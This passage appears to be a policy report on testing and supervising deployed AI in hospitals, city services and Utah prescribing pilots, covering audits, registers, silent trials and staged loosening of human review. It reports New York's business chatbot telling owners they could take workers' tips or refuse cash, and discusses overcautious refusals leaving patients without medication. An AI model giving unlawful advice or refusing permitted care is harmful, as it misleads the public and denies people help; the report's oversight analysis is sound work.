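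Nong's team suggested reasons why hospitals skip testing their AI, including cost, a shortage of technical skills, the lack of financial reward and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Small hospitals also have too few patients to test a model well. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* links limited data in rural areas to weaker evaluation of models. If a rural hospital has 30 sepsis cases a year and its alert catches 18, the alert's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%, which is too wide a range to show whether the alert works.

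Adoption is moving faster than these surveys of testing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI by 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was software that listens to an appointment and writes the clinical note. Critical access hospitals were less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but there was no clear difference for generative AI. So some of the hospitals least able to test AI are acquiring tools that are harder to test, because a clinical note has no single right answer to compare it with.

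### The plan for assurance laboratories

Outside laboratories could test models for the many hospitals that cannot test them well themselves. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a nonprofit whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. In a January 2024 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, CHAI's leaders and two senior federal health officials proposed a national network of assurance laboratories. Each laboratory would hold patient records the developer had never seen, run the model on them and report how well it worked for different groups. A small hospital could read the report before buying, and a developer would not have to repeat the same test for hundreds of customers.

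Critics objected to who would run the laboratories. CHAI's early members included Google, Microsoft and leading academic hospitals. Some of them develop medical AI and hold the large collections of records that a laboratory needs, so a start-up might have had to submit its product to a competitor or a competitor's partner. In 2024, several Republican members of Congress raised this conflict of interest and warned that established firms could control the rules for new ones. CHAI responded with draft standards that would require laboratories to disclose their ties to developers. Disclosure helps buyers interpret a report, but the standards would still have allowed the same organisations to do the testing.

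The sepsis studies also suggest a technical limit on what such laboratories can do. A laboratory that pooled Michigan's patients with MetroHealth's would report an average that fits neither hospital, and it could not tell either one which threshold to use. But it could have exposed the first version's weakness before hundreds of hospitals installed it. Laboratories would have been most useful for rejecting poor products, and each hospital would still have needed to test the ones that passed.

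The network does not seem to have appeared as proposed. In June 2025 CHAI began working with the Joint Commission, the largest body that accredits US hospitals. Joint Commission (2025) announced that the two would produce guidance, tools and a certification programme, aiming to reach more than 80% of the country's healthcare organisations. CHAI had proposed laboratories to test products, but this programme concerns how hospitals manage those products.

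### The Joint Commission's certificate

The Joint Commission and CHAI published their guidance in September 2025. Its seven elements include governance, privacy, monitoring, bias assessment and voluntary reporting of safety events (Becker's Hospital Review, *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*). Under the guidance, hospitals should validate tools locally before deploying them and keep monitoring them afterwards (Healthcare Purchasing News, *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings*). But CHAI (2025) states that each organisation may interpret the guidance flexibly to suit its context, so a hospital with two technicians could perhaps satisfy it by reading the vendor's figures carefully.

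The Joint Commission then launched a voluntary certificate for responsible AI use in June 2026. It covers five areas, including how an organisation evaluates the safety and effectiveness of its tools, but it does not validate the tools themselves, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy says CHAI has written playbooks to help organisations prepare, including one on overseeing outside vendors. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health network, announced that it was the first to earn the certificate.

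The Joint Commission's role here resembles that of internal audit in a bank. A reviewer could confirm that a hospital has a sound policy for testing sepsis alerts without learning that the hospital's alert misses half of sepsis cases. Patients would learn more from the certificate if the hospital had to publish the results of local tests for its riskiest tools. The certificate is also likely to attract hospitals that already test their tools, since an independent hospital that can't afford an analyst has little reason to apply.

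Those hospitals might gain more from copying the method of the four-site sepsis study. Each health system there ran the same analysis on its own records, and the researchers combined only the results, without sharing patient data. Pooling results this way would help small hospitals, as it would small banks. Twenty rural hospitals with 30 sepsis cases a year each would have 600 cases between them. If an alert caught 60% of those, the plausible range for its true detection rate would be about 56% to 64%. Each hospital would still see its own alert count, which it needs to set a threshold that gives its nurses a manageable number of alerts.

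## City services and the use of audits, registers and public trials

A family on a city's housing list cannot go to another city council for the same help, whereas a patient who distrusts one hospital can sometimes go to another. Some public agencies build their own systems, as with the housing-aid tool that the Carnegie Mellon researchers assessed, but cities often buy software that they could not have written and cannot easily test. Few cities have anything like a bank's validation team, and city services seldom have a regulator that would ask to see such a team's reports. A city also has less financial reason to look for mistakes, because if the system ranks a family too low, another family gets the help and the city spends the same amount.

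Cities do have some advantages. Residents can vote out a mayor, and public records laws can force an agency to release documents. Many places also have a comptroller or auditor-general, a public official who audits agencies without working for them. Cities and lawmakers have five main tools for checking AI systems.

| Instrument | Who does the checking | When |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory outside audit | An auditor whom the system's user must hire | At set intervals during use |
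| Purchasing conditions | The city's buyers, or an assessor they appoint | Before payment, and after updates |
| Public trial | The city, with published aims and results | Before full adoption |
| Comptroller's review | A public audit office outside the agency | Usually long after launch |
| Public register | Residents, journalists and researchers | Once the city publishes an entry |

### New York City's compulsory audits of hiring tools

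New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and which took effect in July 2023, is the main test of a compulsory audit. It governs employers and employment agencies in the city, not the city's own services, so it would not cover a system that ranks families for housing. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

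The audit is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a tool assesses 200 men and advances 100 of them, and assesses 200 women and advances 90. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.45. The auditor divides the second by the first to get an "impact ratio" of 0.9 for women, and does the same for racial groups. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, as *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chooses good candidates, so a tool that picked people at random would score very well.

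The city's rules disqualify anyone from auditing the tool who has helped to develop, distribute or use it, who works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or who has a financial interest in either. These conditions prevent auditors from judging their own work, but the employer still chooses and pays them, as in Gujarat's old system. The rules also let auditors decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

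Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The 373 without an audit had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only if an employer relies solely on a hiring tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was due, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

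This definition would be a poor model for public benefits. The law does not cover a tool if the recruiter treats its score as one factor among several, so involving a person in the decision can remove the outside check.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for 18 months and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applicants, though the law would not cover all such software.

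The audits they found were often hard to interpret because 83% of them lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If another 100 applicants in the example above did not state their sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would fall to 90 in 300 and their impact ratio to 0.6. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be about 1.27. When Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

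The law also lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. If there are too few records, auditors can use test data, as 16% of the reports did. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so those audits give no evidence of how the tool treats people. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

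The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", DLA Piper reports. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, which showed, as in Gujarat, that the first review had been lenient.

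The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly and to ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. In August 2026, a legal overview by Cunningham and Witt (2026) still described the Comptroller's review as the key recent development on the law, which suggests that tougher enforcement had not yet produced a prominent case.

A city could avoid several of these weaknesses when auditing its own services. It knows which systems it uses, so it would not have to let each agency decide whether the law applies. It could choose the auditor itself and require the audit to use its own residents' records. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public archive of audits, because some employers posted each new audit at the same web address, replacing the previous year's. Amsterdam's experience shows why even a careful test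 before launch may not be enough.

### Amsterdam's trial of a welfare-fraud model

In 2021 Amsterdam set out to show that a city could use AI to detect welfare fraud fairly and effectively. Its model, Smart Check, flagged applications for further investigation. It used 15 data points about each application and learned from historical cases, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of algorithms that government bodies use.

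The city tested the model for bias and found that it treated groups differently. Officials adjusted the training data to correct this, and the revised model looked fairer. But when they tried it on live applications between June and August 2023, it wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals significantly more often than men and non-Dutch applicants, MoveTheNeedle.news reports. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

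Correcting a model's bias against one group could move the bias to another. Suppose a city can investigate 100 applications a month, and its model wrongly flags too many foreign nationals. Developers can give less weight to past cases in which investigators found problems with foreign nationals' applications, and the model will then give this group lower risk scores. But if the city still investigates 100 applications, other people will take their places on the list. Unless the model has also become better at recognising sound applications, the same number of innocent people will be investigated.

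Historical data can also hide such a problem. If the records come mostly from people caseworkers had chosen to investigate, they may not be representative of all applicants. A test on those records would show how the model treats people who had already aroused suspicion, whereas a live trial also includes everyone else.

The city found the system neither fair nor effective, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's account of an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Its ineffectiveness was a separate reason to stop, because an ineffective model is not worth keeping even if someone later removes the bias. The same account reports that some biases "remained" after the revision, including one against women, while MoveTheNeedle.news reports that the bias shifted. On either description, the test before the trial had made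 the system look better than it was.

During the trial, some applicants came under suspicion because of a model that the city then abandoned. Running Smart Check in shadow mode would have spared them, but it would not by itself have shown which flags were wrong. To find that out, someone has to investigate the flagged applications, and preferably also a random sample of the others to see what the model missed. A city could do this without telling the investigators which applications the model had flagged, so that the flags do not bias their judgement.

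Amsterdam nevertheless did several things well. It said in advance that it would use the trial to decide whether the new method was better for residents, and it accepted the disappointing result. After the journalists made a public records request, the city also gave them several versions of the model, along with data on how it had assessed real applicants.

### New York's business chatbot

In the autumn of 2023, New York City released a public chatbot that answered business owners' questions about local rules. It was part of MyCity, an online portal for city services. The city called the chatbot a pilot but also promised "actionable and trusted information", according to Allen in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*.

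In March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that New York City's AI chatbot had answered their questions by saying that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and it could not give the correct minimum wage, as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts.

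The chatbot's main safeguard at the time was a note that it might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". After the reports, the city added a more prominent warning to check every answer and not to treat it as legal advice, according to THE CITY (2024). The warning protects the city more than the user, because a shop owner who needs to ask about tips would not recognise a wrong answer. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams said the chatbot needed real-world experience to improve. That would be a reasonable argument for a supervised period, but these answers went straight to the public.

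Users could also rate the answers, and the city's technology office compiled weekly reports on accuracy. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) shows that both revealed little. (The City Comptroller and the State Comptroller are separate officials.) In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The Comptroller calculated that 71% of the feedback was negative, while the technology office preferred to compare negative ratings with all the chatbot's responses, which gives about 2%. Neither figure is an error rate, because annoyed users are probably more likely to leave a rating, and users who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain.

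The office also said that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate, but it had divided by the number of recorded answers, not the number of questions users asked. Using the number of questions, the Comptroller put weekly accuracy in August 2025 at 84.8% to 92.7%. The office had also left out answers that it classed as having "room for improvement".

The auditors then tested the chatbot themselves. When they asked how a business should dispose of its trash, the chatbot replied that it had no information. They repeated the question word for word and got a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response, and so could slightly awkward grammar, which puts people with limited English at a disadvantage. The office's weekly report for August had recorded no inconsistent responses. Asking each question several times, as assessors did in Singapore's pilot, could have revealed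 this fault in an afternoon.

A comptroller meets most of the conditions for independence, because the audited agency does not choose the auditors, set their fee or control publication. But this audit appeared more than two years after the chatbot's launch, and a comptroller can usually only recommend changes. The technology office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, which concerned MyCity as a whole.

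The city shut down the chatbot soon afterwards, though apparently not because of the audit. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said that closing it could save money. His spokesperson said that a member of his transition team had seen the news reports. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and posted on its page that the "beta test has ended". Officials had earlier told the auditors that they had no plans to move it out of beta testing. Amsterdam's trial ended with a decision after about three months, whereas New York's pilot had no evident end date or standard to meet.

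### Conditions in the contract

A city has the most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract. New York could have had its lawyers write 300 questions about business rules, each phrased in three ways, and made part of the vendor's payment depend on the answers. The questions would surely have covered tips, cash and the minimum wage.

A good contract would also let the city bring in an assessor of its choice and publish the findings. The vendor would have to give notice before changing the underlying model, so that the city could repeat the test. The city would keep the records of questions and answers, and could end the contract without penalty if the system failed. A vendor is much less likely to accept these terms once the city depends on its product.

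Asking vendors to fill in a form about their own systems is cheaper but weaker, because the city would be relying on the developer's own tests. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines such self-reports as a way to vet AI for the public sector. The difficulty, as the title suggests, is that vendors may use them as marketing.

Strict conditions achieve little if nobody enforces them. New York City's technology office used about 50 vendors for MyCity, under more than 120 agreements. It paid one of them $2.5 million under contracts that called for a roadmap, project plans and cost estimates, but could not show the City Comptroller that it had received any of these. The office said it had held its vendors accountable. A small town would have fewer contracts to monitor but also fewer staff and less bargaining power, so it might do better to adopt a larger city's terms and ask for that city's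 test results.

### The United Nations toolbox

On 4 November 2026 two UN bodies launched guidance for cities called the Toolbox for People-Centred Smart Cities in the AI Era. One was the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which deals with digital technologies, and the other was UN-Habitat, which works on housing and urban development. *New UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities* (Gibson, 2026) lists the toolbox's four core rules: cities should start from the urban problem rather than the technology, keep public decisions under meaningful human control, strengthen safeguards as the possible impact grows, and recognise that deciding against AI can be a responsible outcome. Amsterdam had decided against using an AI system three years earlier, but only after building it.

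The toolbox sorts uses of AI by a "traffic light" system, in which drafting and transcription need only light safeguards. For uses such as allocating housing or managing welfare, it recommends human rights impact assessments, independent reviews and consultation with the people affected, MoveTheNeedle.news reports. It also recommends a human point of contact, so that complaints reach someone with the authority to act. A companion guide to AI agents in cities includes templates that cover purchasing, according to the ITU.

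This is sensible advice, but no city has to follow it. A city that does must still decide who chooses and pays the independent reviewer. There is no evidence yet on whether the toolbox changes what cities buy or how they test their purchases. Málaga, Dubai and Baghdad are the first pilot cities, and the organisers are inviting others to try the guidance in 2027, according to U4SSC's *Working Group 8 on Guiding Principles and Frameworks for People-Centred Smart Cities*.

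### What a register can reveal

Residents can question an AI system only if they know it exists. Helsinki and Amsterdam were the first cities in the world to open public AI registers, according to their announcement, *Helsinki and Amsterdam first cities in the world*. Helsinki's register describes each system and its purpose, and names the officials responsible for it. Its entries include a chatbot for parking and streets, another for rental housing and a virtual library assistant. The city says in *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services* that the register covers every AI system it currently uses. Since a register reaches only people who look for it, Helsinki's guidance of October 2026 also tells services to disclose AI at the point of use whenever it affects the service a customer receives or how their case is handled.

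Readers cannot tell from a register which systems are missing. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reports that when New York State asked its agencies to disclose AI that could directly affect the public, only 13 of roughly 100 disclosed any. The other agencies might use no such AI, or they might have read the question narrowly, much as employers can read Local Law 144 narrowly.

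New York City's list has a similar weakness. The city reported a record number of algorithmic tools in March 2026, but the State Comptroller found in August that it still had no complete inventory, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Agencies report their own tools, and some risk assessments are voluntary. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had also not finished its procedures for approving tools or monitoring their accuracy and bias. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to assess the tools and take complaints from the public. The city was due to create the office by June 2026 and had budgeted for six posts, but it had announced nothing further by September.

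A complete register entry can also mislead readers. Before the trial of Smart Check, the city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also stated that the model could better identify which applications deserved investigation than a staff member could. Both claims rested on the city's own analysis, and the city may well have believed them, but the live trial contradicted them.

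Registers would be more useful if each entry gave the date of the last test, who carried it out and the error rates for different groups, and if the city had to update the entry when a trial went badly. Readers would still rely on the city's own figures. Journalists could examine how Smart Check had treated applicants only because they obtained the model and the trial data.

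## How a supervised first period is arranged and loosened

Amsterdam moved Smart Check from tests on old records to live applications in one step. A deployer can take smaller steps. Staff first compare the system's outputs with their own decisions, then approve each output, then review outputs that have already taken effect, and finally check only a sample. Once the system is live, each further step saves staff time but lets more errors reach the people affected.

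### From shadow mode to sampling

The table follows the clinic's prescription-renewal program through the usual sequence.

| Stage | What the doctor sees | Harm that can still occur | What the clinic should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The request and the patient's record, but not the program's answer | None from the program's answers, since nobody acts on them | Both decisions, and what later happened to the patient |
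| Approval of every decision | The same, plus the program's answer, before anything reaches the pharmacy | The doctor approves a wrong renewal, or patients run out of tablets while they wait for her | Her decision, her reason for any change and the time she took |
| Review after the fact | The same, hours or days after the renewal | A patient takes an unsuitable drug until the review | Errors, the delay in finding them and whether the clinic reached the patient |
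| Sampling | A fraction of past renewals | Errors outside the sample continue | How the clinic drew the sample, the errors in it and any complaints from outside it |

Shadow mode gives the cleanest comparison because the doctor decides without knowing the program's answer, but it cannot show how she will behave once she sees that answer. In the approval stage, her signature might mean that she agreed with the program or that she barely looked, so the clinic should record how long she took.

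Review after the fact suits reversible decisions. For example, a clinic can call a patient who has had the wrong tablets for two days. But a city can't easily take a flat back from one family and give it to another, so it might reasonably have caseworkers approve every housing decision permanently.

Random sampling can miss rare errors for a long time. If the program renews 400 prescriptions a week and two of them are dangerous, a random 10% sample has about a one in five chance of catching at least one of them. The clinic could add to the sample every renewal for a patient with kidney disease and every case that a pharmacist queried.

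### A silent trial at a children's hospital

Hospital researchers often call shadow mode a "silent trial". *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys had a blockage. It had reached an AUC of 0.90 on earlier data. The team then ran it on new patients as they arrived and hid the predictions from the clinicians.

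The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The new patients differed from the earlier ones in age and in which kidney had the blockage, and the format of the images had changed. After the team dealt with these problems, the model reached 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. The silent trial revealed the change of format, which a test on the old images could not have done, before the model's errors could harm infants.

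A silent trial also lets a hospital try different settings safely, as the Boston researchers did when they simulated muting for the sepsis alert.

### What to settle before the first case

The deployer and developer need to agree on the rules for loosening supervision before they start, because both will find it harder to be strict once patients and staff rely on the system. They should first decide who employs the supervisors. The developer's doctors know the product well, but their employer wants the supervised period to end. The clinic's doctors have more reason to protect their patients, though they may also want the period to end because supervising takes up their time.

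A rule for moving to the next stage can use a number of cases, a level of performance or both. A number of cases alone is a poor rule because the system would advance even if it handled them badly. A better rule for the clinic would require 250 renewals, a minimum rate of agreement with the doctors and no missed drug interaction that could cause serious harm. A separate rule should return the program to full approval after such a missed interaction, without waiting for a meeting.

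If the developer changes the model after 240 renewals, only the next ten are direct evidence about the new version. But if the clinic restarted the count after every small fix, such as a corrected spelling mistake, the program would never leave the first stage. The clinic could instead run the 240 recorded cases through the new version and restart the count if any important answer changed. It should also restart the count after an update that lets the program do something new, such as renew another class of drug, because the old cases contain no evidence about that.

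### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah publishes its agreements with companies that test AI under a temporary waiver of state rules, so outsiders can examine how these choices work in practice. Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant, began renewing prescriptions there in January 2026. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* calls the pilot the first in the country to authorise autonomous renewals by AI. The pilot covers about 190 medicines and patients pay $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

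The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets out the terms that both sides signed in October 2025 for a system that renews prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or prescription label. The system checks the details with an electronic prescription network, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't change a dose or start a new drug. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

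Under the original agreement, a Utah-licensed physician would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would review every decision after the fact, and then they would review 5–10% of renewals each month. In the first two stages, they would also judge how well the system took the patient's history and screened for drug interactions. This requirement is good because a system can reach the right answer from a wrong history, as the colonoscopy application in Singapore did.

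Doctronic must log every decision point and send the state a monthly report on accepted and refused requests, how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision, and complaints. Agreement on refusals matters because physicians could agree with every renewal an overcautious system makes while it leaves other patients without medication. The company must also report harm to patients, but only harm "of which Participant becomes aware", so the reports may miss a patient who goes to hospital three weeks after a renewal and never tells Doctronic.

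Doctronic's original agreement is weakest on what the system must achieve to advance. It lists measures, such as how often the system agrees with physicians, but sets no passing figure for any of them. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a company can propose benchmarks, which the state must approve, and that the state publishes the agreed standard.

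### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended immediately, because they were concerned that the system would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The board has only an advisory role, and the Utah Department of Commerce refused a day later. Its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was still reviewing every decision, that the reviewers scored each disagreement for risk, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This answer was reasonable for the first stage, but the board's concern applied at least as much to later stages, when a renewal reaches the pharmacy before any physician sees it.

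In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen objected to treating renewals as low-risk paperwork, because a renewal often requires judgement about whether the patient's condition has changed, a laboratory test is overdue or a new drug interacts with an old one. Doctronic's system asks about all of these, but it depends partly on what the patient remembers.

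Utah later tightened the scheme. The state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, list third-party validation of the company's data and stricter requirements for continuity of care. The state also removed two medications from the list of drugs: butalbital, for headaches, and flecainide, for irregular heartbeats.

The most useful change was to count prescriptions separately for each group of medicines. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group now needs 250 filled prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must approve the move. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets could have counted toward giving the system control over blood thinners. The original drug list has at least nine classes, so if the groups follow those classes, the first stage now covers at least 2,250 prescriptions.

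Nonalgorithmic reports, using data that journalists obtained, that patients made 2,317 refill requests between January and September 2026 and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. If only completed renewals count, at most two groups had reached 250 by the end of September. The other requests could include cases that the system sent to physicians, refusals and attempts that patients abandoned. Many referrals might reflect sensible caution, while many abandoned attempts might mean that the service was hard to use.

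Doctronic claims 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, the AI usually erred towards caution, and most disagreements carried mild risk. These early results are encouraging, but the company supplied the data, and the outside evaluation had only begun when the state presented them. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension needs the office's approval.

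### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system start a treatment. Nolla Health's system examines photographs of an adult's face, asks about the patient's health and chooses from pre-approved creams and gels for mild to moderate acne. It can't prescribe tablets or treat anyone who is pregnant. The pilot is one of three that could eventually provide medicines or care plans without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026).

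Press reports and the state's own description disagree about how physicians will supervise it.

| | Doctronic | Nolla, according to the press | Nolla, according to the state's FAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before issue | First 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | First 100 patients | Every prescription, by two independent physicians |
| Review after the fact | Next 1,000 patients | Daily, for the next 400 or 500 patients | Weekly |
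| Sampling | 5–10% of renewals each month | Weekly | At least 10% each month |
| Condition for leaving the first stage | State approval, with no agreement rate set in the original agreement | Number of patients | At least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops |

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) says the second stage ends at the 500th patient. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a second stage of 500 patients, which would end at the 600th. The interval between reviews matters more than those extra 100 patients. If the system prescribed an unsuitable cream to someone with a skin allergy, a daily review could stop the treatment after one or two applications, but a weekly review might come after seven.

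The FAQ's condition for advancing is better than a count of patients. A "hard stop" is a rule that forbids the system from treating someone, such as a patient under 18, so missing a single one should delay promotion even if the physicians agree with everything else. The 95% threshold is less demanding than it looks, because Nolla had already claimed that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. The system can therefore perform slightly worse in the pilot than the company says it did before and still pass.

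Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, he calls the first hundred patients "really critically important", but adds that the company has already tested more than 10,000 cases and that this is "just a chance to do it live". He may well be right about the earlier tests, but a supervisor who expects a system to pass is a poor judge of whether a doubtful case counts as a disagreement.

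After a critical failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event in Nolla's pilot, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, stop autonomous prescribing and return to physician review of every case. The FAQ lists no similar trigger for a gradual decline. If agreement fell from 97% to 90% over six months without a serious injury, someone would have to notice the trend and decide to act.

The rules on updates are also incomplete. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to Nolla's written proposal, which contains its safety protocol. But a developer can retrain a model without changing the protocol. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates and for using clinical outcomes in training, yet its stages have no rule for restarting the count of reviewed prescriptions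 after an update. The 250th prescription that physicians review in a group could therefore come from a different version of the system than the first.

State supervision doesn't settle whether these products also need federal review. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device that the FDA should have assessed before launch. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and its AI office accepts that the pilots don't change the FDA's authority.

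### California's driverless cars

California permits driverless cars in stages, starting with a supervisor behind the wheel. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one and a third for public use. A company must apply for each permit and does not advance automatically after driving a certain number of miles. To carry paying passengers, it also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

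The DMV can also return a company to an earlier stage. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, which in effect returned it to the first stage.

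In November 2026 the state withdrew permission for Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, to drive on freeways without a human driver, but the company could still carry passengers on city streets. Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that several Waymo cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

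A partial restriction like this is often better than a choice between full permission and a complete ban. Waymo's analysis of its own record found far fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, but cars with a good average may still handle one kind of road badly. The state could restrict freeway driving because it was separable from the rest of the service. Doctronic's medicine groups would let Utah do something similar, for example by returning blood thinners to full physician approval while the system continued to renew allergy tablets.

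### Who decides to loosen control

California and Utah both give a public body a say in when a developer may reduce human control. In Utah, the state's AI office must approve Doctronic's move from the first stage to the second, and Nolla must apply to advance. It is less clear who approves Doctronic's move to the third stage, sampling, because the state told the medical board only that this stage could begin if the system "is deemed safe" in the first two.

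Many other deployers decide for themselves. A hospital that runs a silent trial usually chooses when to switch the system on, and a US bank can use an unvalidated model under temporary limits that it sets itself. This is less worrying when the deployer bought the system, because the developer has no say in the decision. At a bank that built its own loan model, credit officers who want the model's decisions to keep needing human approval may have to persuade the executive who paid for it.

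Utah's companies have a financial reason to want looser control. If a physician costs $120 an hour and spends five minutes on a renewal, the review costs $10, more than twice the $4 that Doctronic charges. The state has no such incentive, but its AI office must by law foster innovation as well as protect the public. The office also had about 40 new proposals to evaluate when it asked the medical board for help, which could leave little time to question a company's monthly figures.

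The office can use outside assessors for some of that work. Nolla's agreement allows it to share de-identified patient data with state-vetted auditors, and the FAQ describes auditing firms and academic organisations that review decision logs and test the safeguards. These assessors can advise the state but cannot themselves hold a system at its current stage. They would have more influence if the state required them to regrade a random sample of cases before each promotion, without seeing the company physicians' decisions. For Doctronic, regrading 50 of the 250 prescriptions in each group would take a physician perhaps a day or two.

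Utah is also considering a permanent version of this sequence, modelled on how doctors qualify. Its slides for the medical board outline a system in which the FDA evaluates an AI's training, the state monitors a "digital residency", and the licensing division enforces the rules afterwards. Doctronic's reviewing physicians work for the company, whereas junior doctors do not employ their assessors, so the comparison with medical training supports using outside reviewers.

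## How many supervised cases are enough

Utah requires physicians to review 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before Doctronic's system can leave the first stage. Even if they found no errors, the system could plausibly be wrong in up to 1.2% of cases. This figure assumes that reviewers notice every error and that the cases are independent. If either assumption fails, the error rate could plausibly be higher.

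### The rule of three

If the renewal program makes a mistake in 5% of cases, each case has a 95% chance of being clean. The chance of two clean cases in a row is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the chance of 100 in a row is only 0.6%. A clinic that has just seen 100 clean cases can therefore reasonably rule out an error rate of 5%. It can't rule out 1%, because a program with that rate gets through 100 cases without a mistake 37% of the time.

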